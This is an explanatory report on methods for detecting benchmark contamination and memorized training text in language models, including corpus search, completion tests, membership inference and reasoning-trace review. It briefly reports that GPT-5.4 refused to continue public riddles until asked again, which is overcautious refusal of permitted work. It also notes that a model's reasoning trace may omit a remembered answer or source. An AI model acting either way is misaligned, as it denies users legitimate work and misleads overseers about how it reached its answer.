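The suffix array stores only the positions: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. Wherever a search string occurs, a suffix starts with it, and sorting puts all those suffixes next to each other. To count the occurrences of "a", a program finds the first and last suffixes that begin with "a" and counts the entries from one to the other, which gives four. It finds each one by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion entries. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, infini-gram counts a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

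The index takes up 3.5 times as much space as the tokenized text. For *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a type of compressed index common in genetics that needs only 44% as much space as the text. This let them search 46 terabytes, mostly from the web, for questions from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and counted the share of pieces that occurred anywhere in a corpus. They called a question dirty if the share was 80% or more, and clean if it was below 20%. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte collection of filtered web text, 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, were dirty. None of the questions from a newer benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, were dirty.

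A question can be dirty without its answer having leaked. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty questions appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, but 10.9% appeared without any answer, and about 1% were false alarms. For example, the question "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a page of disconnected English phrases. In a web crawl from early 2025, 30.2% of the dirty questions appeared without an answer. An investigator therefore has to read the matching pages, not just count matches.

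Near-duplicate matching tolerates small differences. A common method, MinHash, breaks each document into short overlapping sequences and compares compact fingerprints of them to estimate how much two documents share. It can catch a copied page with a new headline or a few changed words. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search tool that accepts inexact matches within a phrase, lists 36 cases of benchmark contamination that only the inexact search flagged.

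### What one match proves

OLMoTrace works in the other direction, starting from a model's answer and finding passages in it that also occur in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025, *OLMoTrace*) built it for OLMo, the family of open models that includes Olmo 3. One of these models was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. Starting at each position in the answer, the program finds the longest stretch within a sentence that occurs verbatim in the training data, then drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. In a test on 98 conversations, this took about four and a half seconds per answer.

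One of their examples is a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. A player picks four numbers from one to ten, and a lottery then draws four. Matching at least two wins a prize, and matching all four wins the grand prize. The problem asks how likely the grand prize is, given that the player has won a prize. The model answered correctly, and OLMoTrace found one line of its working in the data from the last stage of training:

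C(10, 4) = 10! / (4! (10 − 4)!) = 210

The match proves that this line was in the training data, so the model could have memorized that there are 210 ways to choose four numbers from ten. But the model may instead have calculated the answer, because anyone who applies the standard formula to these numbers will write much the same line. Liu and colleagues warn against treating OLMoTrace's matches as causes of the output.

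The match is even weaker evidence about the solution as a whole, because the answer can be worked out without knowing that there are 210 possible draws. Of those draws, 90 match exactly two of the player's numbers, 24 match three and one matches all four. So 115 draws win a prize, and the probability that a winning draw matches all four numbers is 1/115. A training document with the lottery problem and the count of 115 would have been much stronger evidence of retrieval.

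### Discounting common wording

Short matches turn up in almost any text, even when the writer copied nothing. In the infini-gram study, Liu and colleagues compared human-written documents with a 360-billion-token corpus that did not contain them, after removing heavily overlapping documents from the corpus. At each token in the human-written documents, they looked for the longest run of tokens just before it that also occurred in the corpus. At least half the time, that run was six tokens or longer.

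Length is not enough either, since some long passages, such as software licences, appear on millions of pages. OLMoTrace ranks matches by multiplying the shares of the training data that each token makes up. If four common tokens each made up 1% of the training data, the product would be one in 100 million, and chance alone would produce that sequence about 46,000 times in 4.6 trillion tokens. If each token instead made up only one in 100,000, the product would be 10⁻²⁰, and chance would almost never produce the sequence. OLMoTrace's developers first ranked matches by length, and found that switching to this product led to slightly more relevant documents.

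The calculation wrongly treats tokens as independent. The name of an obscure theorem may consist of rare tokens, but everyone who cites the theorem has to use it. It therefore helps to count how many documents contain the phrase and to check whether the mathematics requires that wording. A misprint or an arbitrary constant that occurs in only one earlier paper is good evidence of copying, for the same reason the mistaken hairline was in the copyright case. A standard phrase is about equally likely whether the model derived the answer or retrieved it, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

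### What word matching misses

A program or proof can stay the same even when most of its wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions. Every new name interrupts a match. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, because few of them contained a renamed identifier. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top, because the fragments that still matched also occurred in many other programs. Renaming the variables and the method in a proof would probably cause the same problem.

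Translation removes even more of the wording. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), Yao, Zhuang and colleagues deliberately trained models on translated benchmark questions. The models' scores on the original questions rose, and existing detection methods missed the contamination. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), four open models trained on Arabic versions of benchmark questions all improved on the English MMLU.

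Investigators can search by meaning instead. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data. They took the closest matches to each test question and had another model judge whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test question. They found at least one training item that met this standard for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Exact matching had flagged at most 1.4% of MBPP in each of four large corpora for which Xu and colleagues list results.

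The result for MBPP partly reflects how elementary its exercises are. One is to flatten a nested list, a common building block that many programmers have written independently. But reworded questions can raise scores even when they are rare in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on other MuSR questions, which the models had not seen in any form. In most of their experiments, scores on related benchmarks did not improve. The gain did not come from retrieving the tested answers, but it was much narrower than a general improvement in reasoning.

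A search can miss reworded copies of an answer, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the model never saw it. The standard filters the researchers tried would together have removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates. Suppose a corpus has a 50% chance of containing a reworded version of an answer, and a search would find that version 10.9% of the time if it were there. Finding nothing then lowers the probability only from 50% to 47%.

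### Searching the web in place of the corpus

Outsiders cannot search a closed model's training data, but they can check whether a question and its answer are on the web. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) sampled nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all. They entered the first 150 characters of each question into a search engine and collected the snippets from the top five results. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the snippets and the correct answer appeared there word for word.

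They flagged 13.8% of the questions, or about 71. The rate was 18.1% in STEM subjects, 12.7% in professional subjects, 12.1% in the social sciences and 10.3% in the humanities. Another 40.7% of the questions had some overlap with web text. The rates for single subjects are very uncertain. Philosophy had the highest, 66.7%, but that is six of nine questions, and those six are half of all the flagged questions in the humanities.

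Reddy and Karmakar call their result a lower bound on web exposure, which is reasonable because their method misses reworded copies. It is not a lower bound on what the models trained on, since a page may have gone up after training or a developer may have filtered it out.

They also estimate that contamination added 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points to accuracy, depending on the category. They calculated this by multiplying reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, not by comparing scores on flagged and unflagged questions. For science and engineering this gives 0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4 = 0.054, however well the models did on the flagged questions.

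### Cut-off dates and canary strings

A model's training cut-off is the date of the newest text in its training data. If an answer first appeared after that date, the model cannot have learned it in training. For a closed model, this is often the best evidence outsiders can get.

Comparing an answer's date with the model's stated training cutoff fails if the developer later fine-tunes the model on newer data without changing that date, and it does not cover anything the model finds by searching. It also depends on dating the earliest version of the answer. Someone who dated Erdős problem #397 by its appearance on Bloom's website could miss that a 2012 Chinese competition had already used it. Questions from a new test can also appear in later web data. For example, Xu and colleagues found no questions from the 2024 AIME in two older corpora, but they found three of the 30 in a web crawl from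 early 2025.

A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's authors put in its files so that developers can delete every document that contains it from their training data. If a model can recite the code, it has almost certainly trained on something that contained it, though not necessarily on the question in dispute.

The code protects only text that includes it. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a canary string, but people who quote a question in a blog post or paper may leave the code out. Xu and colleagues found four of GPQA's 448 questions in the first web crawl they searched from 2025 and nine in the next. A developer can also ignore the code, or remove it and keep the questions. A model that cannot recite the code may still have trained on the files, because models do not memorize all their training data.

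### What outsiders can learn about closed models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty took effect in August 2025, though developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. They must also state whether they trained on users' conversations, name any publicly available models whose outputs they trained on, and give the month they last collected data.

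The form therefore covers every training route in the table above, but not in enough detail to settle a dispute about one text. It may show that a developer scraped a site that hosts mathematics papers, but not whether a particular paper was among the training data. For commercially licensed datasets, the developer only has to say that it has some and whether they contain text, images or other media. The mandatory part doesn't cover material the model looks up while in use. The EU's AI Office can fine developers for failing to comply, but it will not check whether they trained on specific works.

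California's *Civil Code section 3111* (AB 2013) has applied since January 2026 and is less detailed. It requires a "high-level summary" that covers, among other things, the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the data was collected, and whether it includes copyrighted material. Developers must also state whether they used synthetic data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. A federal judge refused xAI's request to block enforcement against the company while its challenge to the law proceeds. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November.

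Lawsuits can reveal more, because a judge can order a developer to identify the works it used or to let the other side's experts inspect the data. The results still depend partly on how thoroughly the developer searches its own files. In a copyright case in California, Meta disclosed that it had trained on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge told Meta's lawyers that this number "seems rather fanciful to me".

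### Proving what a training run used

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's account of its training data. The developer would give an auditor the data, the code, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. The auditor would then test whether training on that data could have produced those weights.

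The most direct test is to repeat part of the training, starting from one checkpoint, and see whether the result is close to the next one. This is expensive, so the auditor would do it only for a few segments. A cheaper test relies on the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. For a passage d and weights W, the auditor computes

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

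where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the developer's account is true, the average M for each segment of data should usually be highest at the checkpoint saved right after that segment. Invented checkpoints do not show this pattern.

A dishonest developer might also start from the finished weights and construct a false dataset that leads to them. To prevent this, a verifier would have to require the developer to derive both the random initial weights and the order of the data from a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset. Changing a single bit of the data would then change the whole order.

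Choi and colleagues tried the method mainly on GPT-2, a small model by today's standards. If the new tests used 1% of the data in each segment, they would require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated training. Repeating the training on a segment also exposed hidden data from another source, even when the developer had added as little as 5% to the segment.

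In a dispute about a single proof, however, the hidden text may be one paper among trillions of tokens. The method can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and its inventors say it cannot yet detect copyright violations. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the data is generated during training and its order cannot be fixed in advance. This limitation matters more now than in 2023, because developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning.

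Choi and colleagues called their method an opening proposal, and it seems to have had little effect on regulation so far. The EU and California rely on developers' own descriptions of their data, and neither requires a record that would let an auditor repeat part of the training.

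## Testing the model for memorized answers

An evaluator who cannot inspect the training data can still test the finished model for memorization. These tests also help when the data is public, because searching the data cannot show what the model memorized. The easiest test is to give the model the opening of a text and have it continue.

### Completing a truncated question

Researchers had found that reinforcement learning raised the scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random, but that the same training did little for Meta's Llama. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, considered two explanations. Qwen might be so strong in mathematics that almost any further training helped it, or it might have memorized the tests, so that the training merely led it to recall the answers.

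In one test, each model received the first 60% of every problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and continued the text. The test measured how often the model reproduced the missing text exactly (exact match) and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size, completed 3.8% exactly and answered 2.4% correctly.

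One of the problems asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question and then the correct answer, 7. Many questions could begin that way, so the model could not have used mathematical skill to predict the rest of this one.

Wu and colleagues ran the same test on problems from a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which postdates the models. Given the first 60% of each problem, neither model completed any of them exactly, and they answered only 2% and 1% correctly. Without this control, the 54.6% might only show that mathematics problems are predictable.

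Where the evaluator cuts the text affects the rate of false positives. Given the first 80% of each problem, the models completed 4% to 5% of LiveMathBench problems exactly, because so little was left to guess. On the 2025 AIME, which also took place after the models' release, they completed 10% to 17% from the first 80% but none from the first 60%.

Wu and colleagues also tested random rewards on long arithmetic expressions generated with random numbers, which no model could have memorized. Training on these expressions produced steady improvement only when the rewards were correct. This supports the explanation that Qwen had memorized the tests, but the completion results are stronger evidence because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways too.

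In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) adapted the completion test for newer, mostly closed models. They took 30 riddles from the internet, gave nine models the first 40% of each, and asked them to continue it word for word. In a pilot, the first 20% often did not identify the riddle, while the first 60% left little to complete except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?"

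Fascendini and colleagues scored the continuations with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. A score of 1 means the texts are identical, and they counted 0.8 or more as near-verbatim. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reached that level on 13 of the 30 riddles. All nine models completed a well-known riddle whose answer is an echo, but no model completed certain others, so the test can distinguish between individual texts.

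Asking a model to continue a truncated question can also miss memorized text. Qwen3.5 397B closely paraphrased many of the riddles but reproduced only one of them near-verbatim. GPT-5.4 at first refused to continue four riddles and complied only when the researchers asked again. A model may also remember a solution without remembering the wording of the question, and this test would not detect that.

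For multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to restore it. The idea is sound because someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer but not which wrong answers the examiner chose. Reddy and Karmakar tried this with six models on their 513 MMLU questions, and the models restored an average of 14.2% of the hidden options exactly.

Their headline figure is much higher, with signs of memorization for 72.5% of the questions, because they also counted cases where a model restored an option only partially or filled in a single missing word in the question. They compared the missing-word results with the chance of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary, about 0.002%. That baseline is far too low, because a competent reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. One model, DeepSeek-R1, restored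 76.6% of the options partially and none exactly, which looks more like a scoring fault than memorization.

### Calculating the probability of a passage

A single continuation gives only a yes or a no. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a memorized passage on one attempt and not on the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated how likely a model is to produce a given passage. They split a stretch of 100 tokens into an opening of 50 and a target of 50, and multiplied the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the target:

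p = P(t₁ | opening) × P(t₂ | opening, t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | opening, t₁ … t₄₉)

One pass through the model yields all 50 factors of p, so there is no need to sample thousands of continuations. If the model gives every token a probability of 90%, p is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A model seldom predicts unfamiliar prose with that much confidence for 50 tokens in a row, because most sentences have several points where different words could follow.

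They moved this window through 200 books, ten characters at a time, for 14 models with public weights. For each book they calculated the share of characters that lay inside at least one memorized target. For Llama 3.1 70B and the first Harry Potter book, the share was about 96%. It was 43% when they counted only passages the model would produce at least half the time.

Llama 3.1 70B memorized far less of most books than of Harry Potter. With a threshold of 1%, it had memorized 91% of Harry Potter but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, although it had trained on both. In a random sample of passages from the collection of nearly 200,000 books, it had memorized about 0.6%, but an average like this is of little use in a dispute about one text.

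Cooper and colleagues then tried to recover all of Harry Potter. They prompted the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it generate the most likely continuation it could find, 50 tokens at a time. Whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter, they supplied a new chapter heading. The result was a nearly exact copy of the book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

To check for false positives, they repeated the measurement on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. In one of these books, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly one in 10 quadrillion.

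A high probability for a passage shows that the model has memorized the words, but not which copy they came from. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, yet Phi 4 could continue verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech that are quoted in one such book. It had memorized these words, but probably from other sources.

False negatives are common too. With openings of 50 tokens, the method recovered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, but with openings of 800 tokens it recovered nearly 80%. It also requires an exact match, so a single altered word counts as a failure. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so it can't be used on most closed models.

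The threshold may not carry over to mathematics. A model could assign a very high probability to the standard steps in the lottery problem without having seen them. An evaluator would need to measure the probability the model assigns to comparable proofs written after its training before applying the method to a proof.

### How a German court ruled out coincidence

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a court had to decide whether matching output proved memorization. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, says GEMA alleged that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and reproduced them largely verbatim in answer to simple queries. On 11 November 2025 the court upheld most of GEMA's claims. It was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form,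 according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

The court used a form of completion test. A headnote to the published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), states that a court can establish memorization by comparing the original work with the output of a simple prompt. The lyrics had been in the training data. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court ruled out coincidence as the reason for the match because the lyrics were so long and complex.

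The length of a match is a good reason to rule out coincidence. Suppose a skilled guesser who has never seen a lyric can predict each next word correctly half the time. The chance of getting ten words in a row is about one in a thousand, but the chance of getting 100 is about one in 10³⁰. Mr Justice Zacaroli's warning about one-in-a-million odds has little force here, because no plausible number of attempts would make a 100-word match likely.

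The simplicity of the prompt also matters because a short request for a lyric contains almost none of its wording. If the model is not searching the web, the wording must come from the model itself. When a user has to paste in half of the lyric to get the other half, some of the information comes from the user.

The court's reasoning would be harder to apply to a proof. Nobody can derive the words of an existing song, so once the court had excluded coincidence, memory was the only explanation left. A model that produces a known proof may have derived it, and even then some of the wording would match because the mathematics requires it. As with Jimmy Page's album, showing that the model has the text would show only that it could have copied the proof.

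The judgment is not final. The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a news item on the German music site laut.de. By then the same court had also largely sided with GEMA against the AI music company Suno.

### Inferring membership from the loss

A text in the training data can influence a model even if the model cannot recite it. Membership inference uses the model's loss to test whether it trained on a text, because the loss is usually a little lower for text in the training data. A low loss alone is weak evidence of training, since any good model has a low loss on simple or conventional text. The evaluator also needs to know what the loss would have been if the model had not trained on the text.

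The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, estimates this by training many reference models of the same design, some on data that includes the text x and some on data that does not. The evaluator fits a bell curve to the losses in each group and compares the heights of the two curves at the loss of the model under test:

Λ(x) = p_in(loss on x) / p_out(loss on x)

Suppose the reference models that trained on x average a loss of 2.9, the others average 3.0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the model under test has a loss of 2.9, the likelihood ratio is about 1.65, which would move even odds to a probability of 62%. Unlike the likelihood ratio in the first section, this one bears on whether the text was in the training data, not on whether the model retrieved its answer from that text.

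In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each, to test how well membership inference identifies training texts. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

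When the researchers matched the amount of training data to each model's size by a standard rule and trained in a single pass, as is common in large runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. One likely reason is that training on a text once, among billions of tokens, changes the model's loss on it so little that chance differences between training runs can hide the change. Repetition makes the change larger, and when the researchers trained one model on the same data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. For a model of the same size, the AUC reached 0.753 after a single pass over about one million texts instead of seven million.

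Results for single texts were unstable. Changing the random seed that sets the order of the training data could change a prediction from "in" to "out". Texts from late in training were easier to detect, which suggests that the model partly forgets earlier ones.

Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts, out of some 14 million, that the attack rated most likely to have been in one model's training data, and found that 713 had been. Since half of all the candidate texts were in the training data, this corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5. The model could not readily recite any of the 713. Even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it once. Membership inference and extraction evidently detect different things, so a negative result from one doesn't refute a positive result from the other.

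Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 for attacks that take less compute and need no reference models. Many of these studies used texts from before a model's training cut-off as members and later texts as non-members. The two groups then differ in topics and vocabulary, so an attack can separate them by date and appear to detect which texts the model was trained on. In controlled comparisons, attacks without reference models often did little better than guessing.

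Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that this problem is fundamental. To measure an attack's false positive rate, an evaluator would need a comparable model that had not trained on the text, which for a frontier model means another full training run. A newer method, from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), does not need the model's loss. It samples several continuations of a text's opening and measures how much of the true continuation's wording they contain. Evaluators can therefore use it on closed models, but conventional text may still score high even if the model never trained on it.

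### Testing for the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) presents a way to control false accusations without reference models. A benchmark file often lists its questions in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file would not be expected to assign that order a higher probability than any other, but a model that has memorized part of the file may.

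The evaluator joins the questions in their published order, calculates the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence, and does the same for many random shufflings. The result is a p-value:

p = (1 + number of shufflings at least as probable as the published order) / (1 + number of shufflings)

If the published order beats all 99 shufflings, p is 0.01, meaning a model that had never seen the file would produce this result only once in 100 tests. To make the test more sensitive without more computation, Oren and colleagues also divided the file into sections, compared the published order with shufflings inside each, and combined the differences in one statistical test. When they planted benchmarks in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they could detect test sets of only 1,000 questions. They found little evidence of widespread contamination in publicly available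 models.

The guarantee holds only if the published order is arbitrary. If the questions run from easy to hard, or several in a row refer to the same passage, a model may assign that order a higher probability without having seen it. The test also misses contamination that does not preserve the order, for instance when a developer shuffles the questions or the training data includes them one at a time from different websites. It would probably have missed most of the reworded duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data.

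The shuffling test doesn't work for a single answer. One Erdős problem has no order to shuffle, and a capable model should assign a higher probability to a proof's steps in their logical order even if it hasn't memorized the proof.

### Changing the question

A model that relies on a memorized answer should do worse when the question changes, provided the new version is no harder. The mildest change rewords the question but keeps the answer. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o paraphrase 100 MMLU questions. The average accuracy of the six models they tested fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the paraphrases, and to 54.5% on versions that also replaced important names with indirect descriptions.

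These results are too noisy to support strong conclusions about any one model. GPT-4o did better on the paraphrases than on the originals (67.7% against 58.8%), perhaps because it had written them. Reddy and Karmakar give the average accuracy on the original questions as 66.0% in a second table, which would make the drop for indirect descriptions 11.5 points instead of 7.0. Rewording can also make a question less clear. An evaluator can check for this by giving both versions to people who have seen neither.

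*Reasoning or Memorization* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison using *xiehouyu*, two-part Chinese sayings in which the speaker gives the first part and leaves the listener to work out the second. For example, "Confucius moves house" suggests "nothing but books", which means that someone keeps losing, because the words for "book" and "lose" are both pronounced *shū*. The researchers collected rare sayings from a dictionary, had linguistics students invent 243 new ones, and asked models to pick the intended meaning of each from four options.

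Chinese speakers scored 71.5% on the unfamiliar dictionary sayings and 68.6% on the new ones, so the new ones were only slightly harder. Six leading Chinese models averaged 90.6% and 67.0%, a gap of 23.6 points. Models from American companies had an average gap of 5.1 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the Chinese models had memorized many more of the rare sayings, probably because they trained on more Chinese text. The gap may understate how much the models memorized, because the students based most of the new sayings on puns from existing ones, and remembering the old saying would help with the new one.

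A simple calculation shows why a large gap is informative and a small one is not. Let r be the share of old questions whose answers the model remembers, and s the probability that it solves a question without remembering the answer. Then:

accuracy on old questions = r + (1 − r) × s

accuracy on new questions = s

gap = r × (1 − s)

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.8% on the rare dictionary sayings and 64.9% on the new ones. This gap of 30.9 points implies that r is about 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.4% and 92.6%, so it had no gap. But this kind of comparison is less able to detect memorization in stronger models, because they solve more of the new sayings and so leave less room for a gap. Even if Gemini had remembered every dictionary saying, its gap would have been only 7.4 points. With fewer than 300 sayings in each group, chance alone can shift the gap by about 4.5 points either way, so Gemini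 could have remembered half of the dictionary sayings without the test revealing it.

An evaluator can get a clearer result by changing the question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Fascendini and colleagues did this with their 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and there is no trick. The nine models averaged 84.9% on the originals but 50.7% on the altered riddles. The 100 human participants averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions, so the altered riddles were not harder in themselves.

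The drop has two possible causes. A model may retrieve the answer to the original riddle, or it may have learned from many riddles to expect a trick. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, they looked for a trick where there was none, which is consistent with both causes. The better a model recited a riddle in the completion test, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version, which suggests that memory of the particular riddle played a part. But Llama 3.3 70B recited only three of the 30 riddles near-verbatim, and its accuracy still fell from 73.4% to 50.4%. A general habit of expecting tricks probably explains much of that drop.

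Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had recited equally many of the original riddles from memory. On the altered riddles, Claude's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 34.6%, while Gemini's fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%. Gemini evidently accounted for most of the changes. Its success shows that it could solve riddles like these, but it may still have retrieved the answers to the originals. The researchers did not let any of the models write a reasoning trace before answering, so they might do better with one.

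Another approach is to remove information that the solver needs, so that a correct answer suggests memorization. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, then asks the solver to translate new ones. For every example sentence, they counted the questions that depend on a word found in no other example, then deleted the sentence with the highest count. In a Pali puzzle, for instance, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it.

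In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one question was missing a word needed to answer it. Majmudar and Filatova told three leading models to decline to answer when the information was insufficient. The models rarely declined and often gave the correct answer anyway.

Some of those answers must have drawn on something outside the puzzle, but not necessarily a memory of it. A model may have learned some Pali from other texts. It may also have inferred the missing word from related forms, since the count treats every string between two spaces as a separate word and ignores shared stems and endings. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator could replace the language with an invented one or check whether the model can complete the puzzle's published solution.

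### How training to reason hides the signs

Many of these tests assume that a model is unusually confident about text it has seen. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the training that turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model can weaken this signal. The researchers deliberately contaminated models by fine-tuning them on benchmark questions and answers, then ran several kinds of detection test, including some based on the loss and some that altered the questions. The tests could detect the contamination at first, but most of the signal was gone after even a short round of reinforcement learning.

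The reason is that this kind of training narrows the difference between the probabilities the model gives to seen and unseen solutions, and the detectors depend on that difference. The researchers also studied models that could already reason, which they contaminated at the very end of training with benchmark answers and reasoning traces. Most detectors did little better than guessing on these models, because the models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen.

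If reinforcement learning greatly reduces a test's ability to detect contamination, a negative result is almost no evidence that a model is clean. Suppose a hypothetical test flags 60% of contaminated models and 5% of clean ones. A clean model is then 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, times as likely to pass as a contaminated one. If reinforcement learning lowers the detection rate to 10%, the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06.

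Reinforcement learning does not remove every trace of memorized text. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both went through extensive reinforcement learning, and they could still recite 13 of the riddles. Completion tests can therefore still detect widely copied texts, but they may miss an obscure paper that a model saw once or twice. Developers could help by keeping a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and letting evaluators test it too.

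### What each test needs and can establish

Some of the tests work through an ordinary chat window, while others need token probabilities or thousands of extra training runs.

| Test | What the evaluator needs | What a positive result can establish | Why it may miss memorized answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a truncated text | The text and the model's output, plus unseen texts for comparison | The model can recite this text | The model refuses, paraphrases, or remembers only the solution |
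| Probability of a passage | The text and the model's token probabilities | The words are stored in the model, from whatever source | The opening is too short, or the stored wording differs slightly |
| Membership inference | The model's loss and, for the strongest form, many reference models | The text was somewhat more likely to be in the training data | One reading leaves almost no trace |
| Published order | Token probabilities and a benchmark in arbitrary order | The model saw the benchmark file, or a large part of it | The questions leaked singly or in another order |
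| Reworded or new questions | Versions that people find equally hard | Familiarity with the old questions raised the score | A strong model solves the new ones too |
| Changed answers | Versions to which the old answer is wrong | The model follows the old answer or a habit learned from similar questions | The model notices the change |
| Missing information | Questions that depend on a known piece of information | The model used knowledge from outside the question | The model declines to answer, or remembers too little |

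## Reading the reasoning trace and checking that it can be trusted

Memory tests show what a model can recall, but not what it did when it produced a disputed answer. To find that out, an investigator needs the process record of that run, especially the reasoning trace. The trace sometimes shows that the model remembered the answer. But a model can also use a remembered answer without mentioning it, so the investigator has to test whether the trace can be trusted.

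### What the record contains

For a short question, the record may be a single trace. On a research problem, a system may make hundreds of attempts, run programs, search the web and divide the work among several copies of a model.

| Part of the record | What an investigator can learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | The order in which ideas appeared, and any sources the model named | The model may leave steps or sources out |
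| Summary of the trace | The main line of argument | A passing mention of a source may be lost |
| Tool calls and their results | Searches, pages opened, programs run | Recall from the weights leaves no entry |
| Failed attempts | How often the model failed, and what else it tried | Developers may keep only the successful run |
| Messages between agents | Which agent introduced an idea | The idea's source may be in another agent's record |

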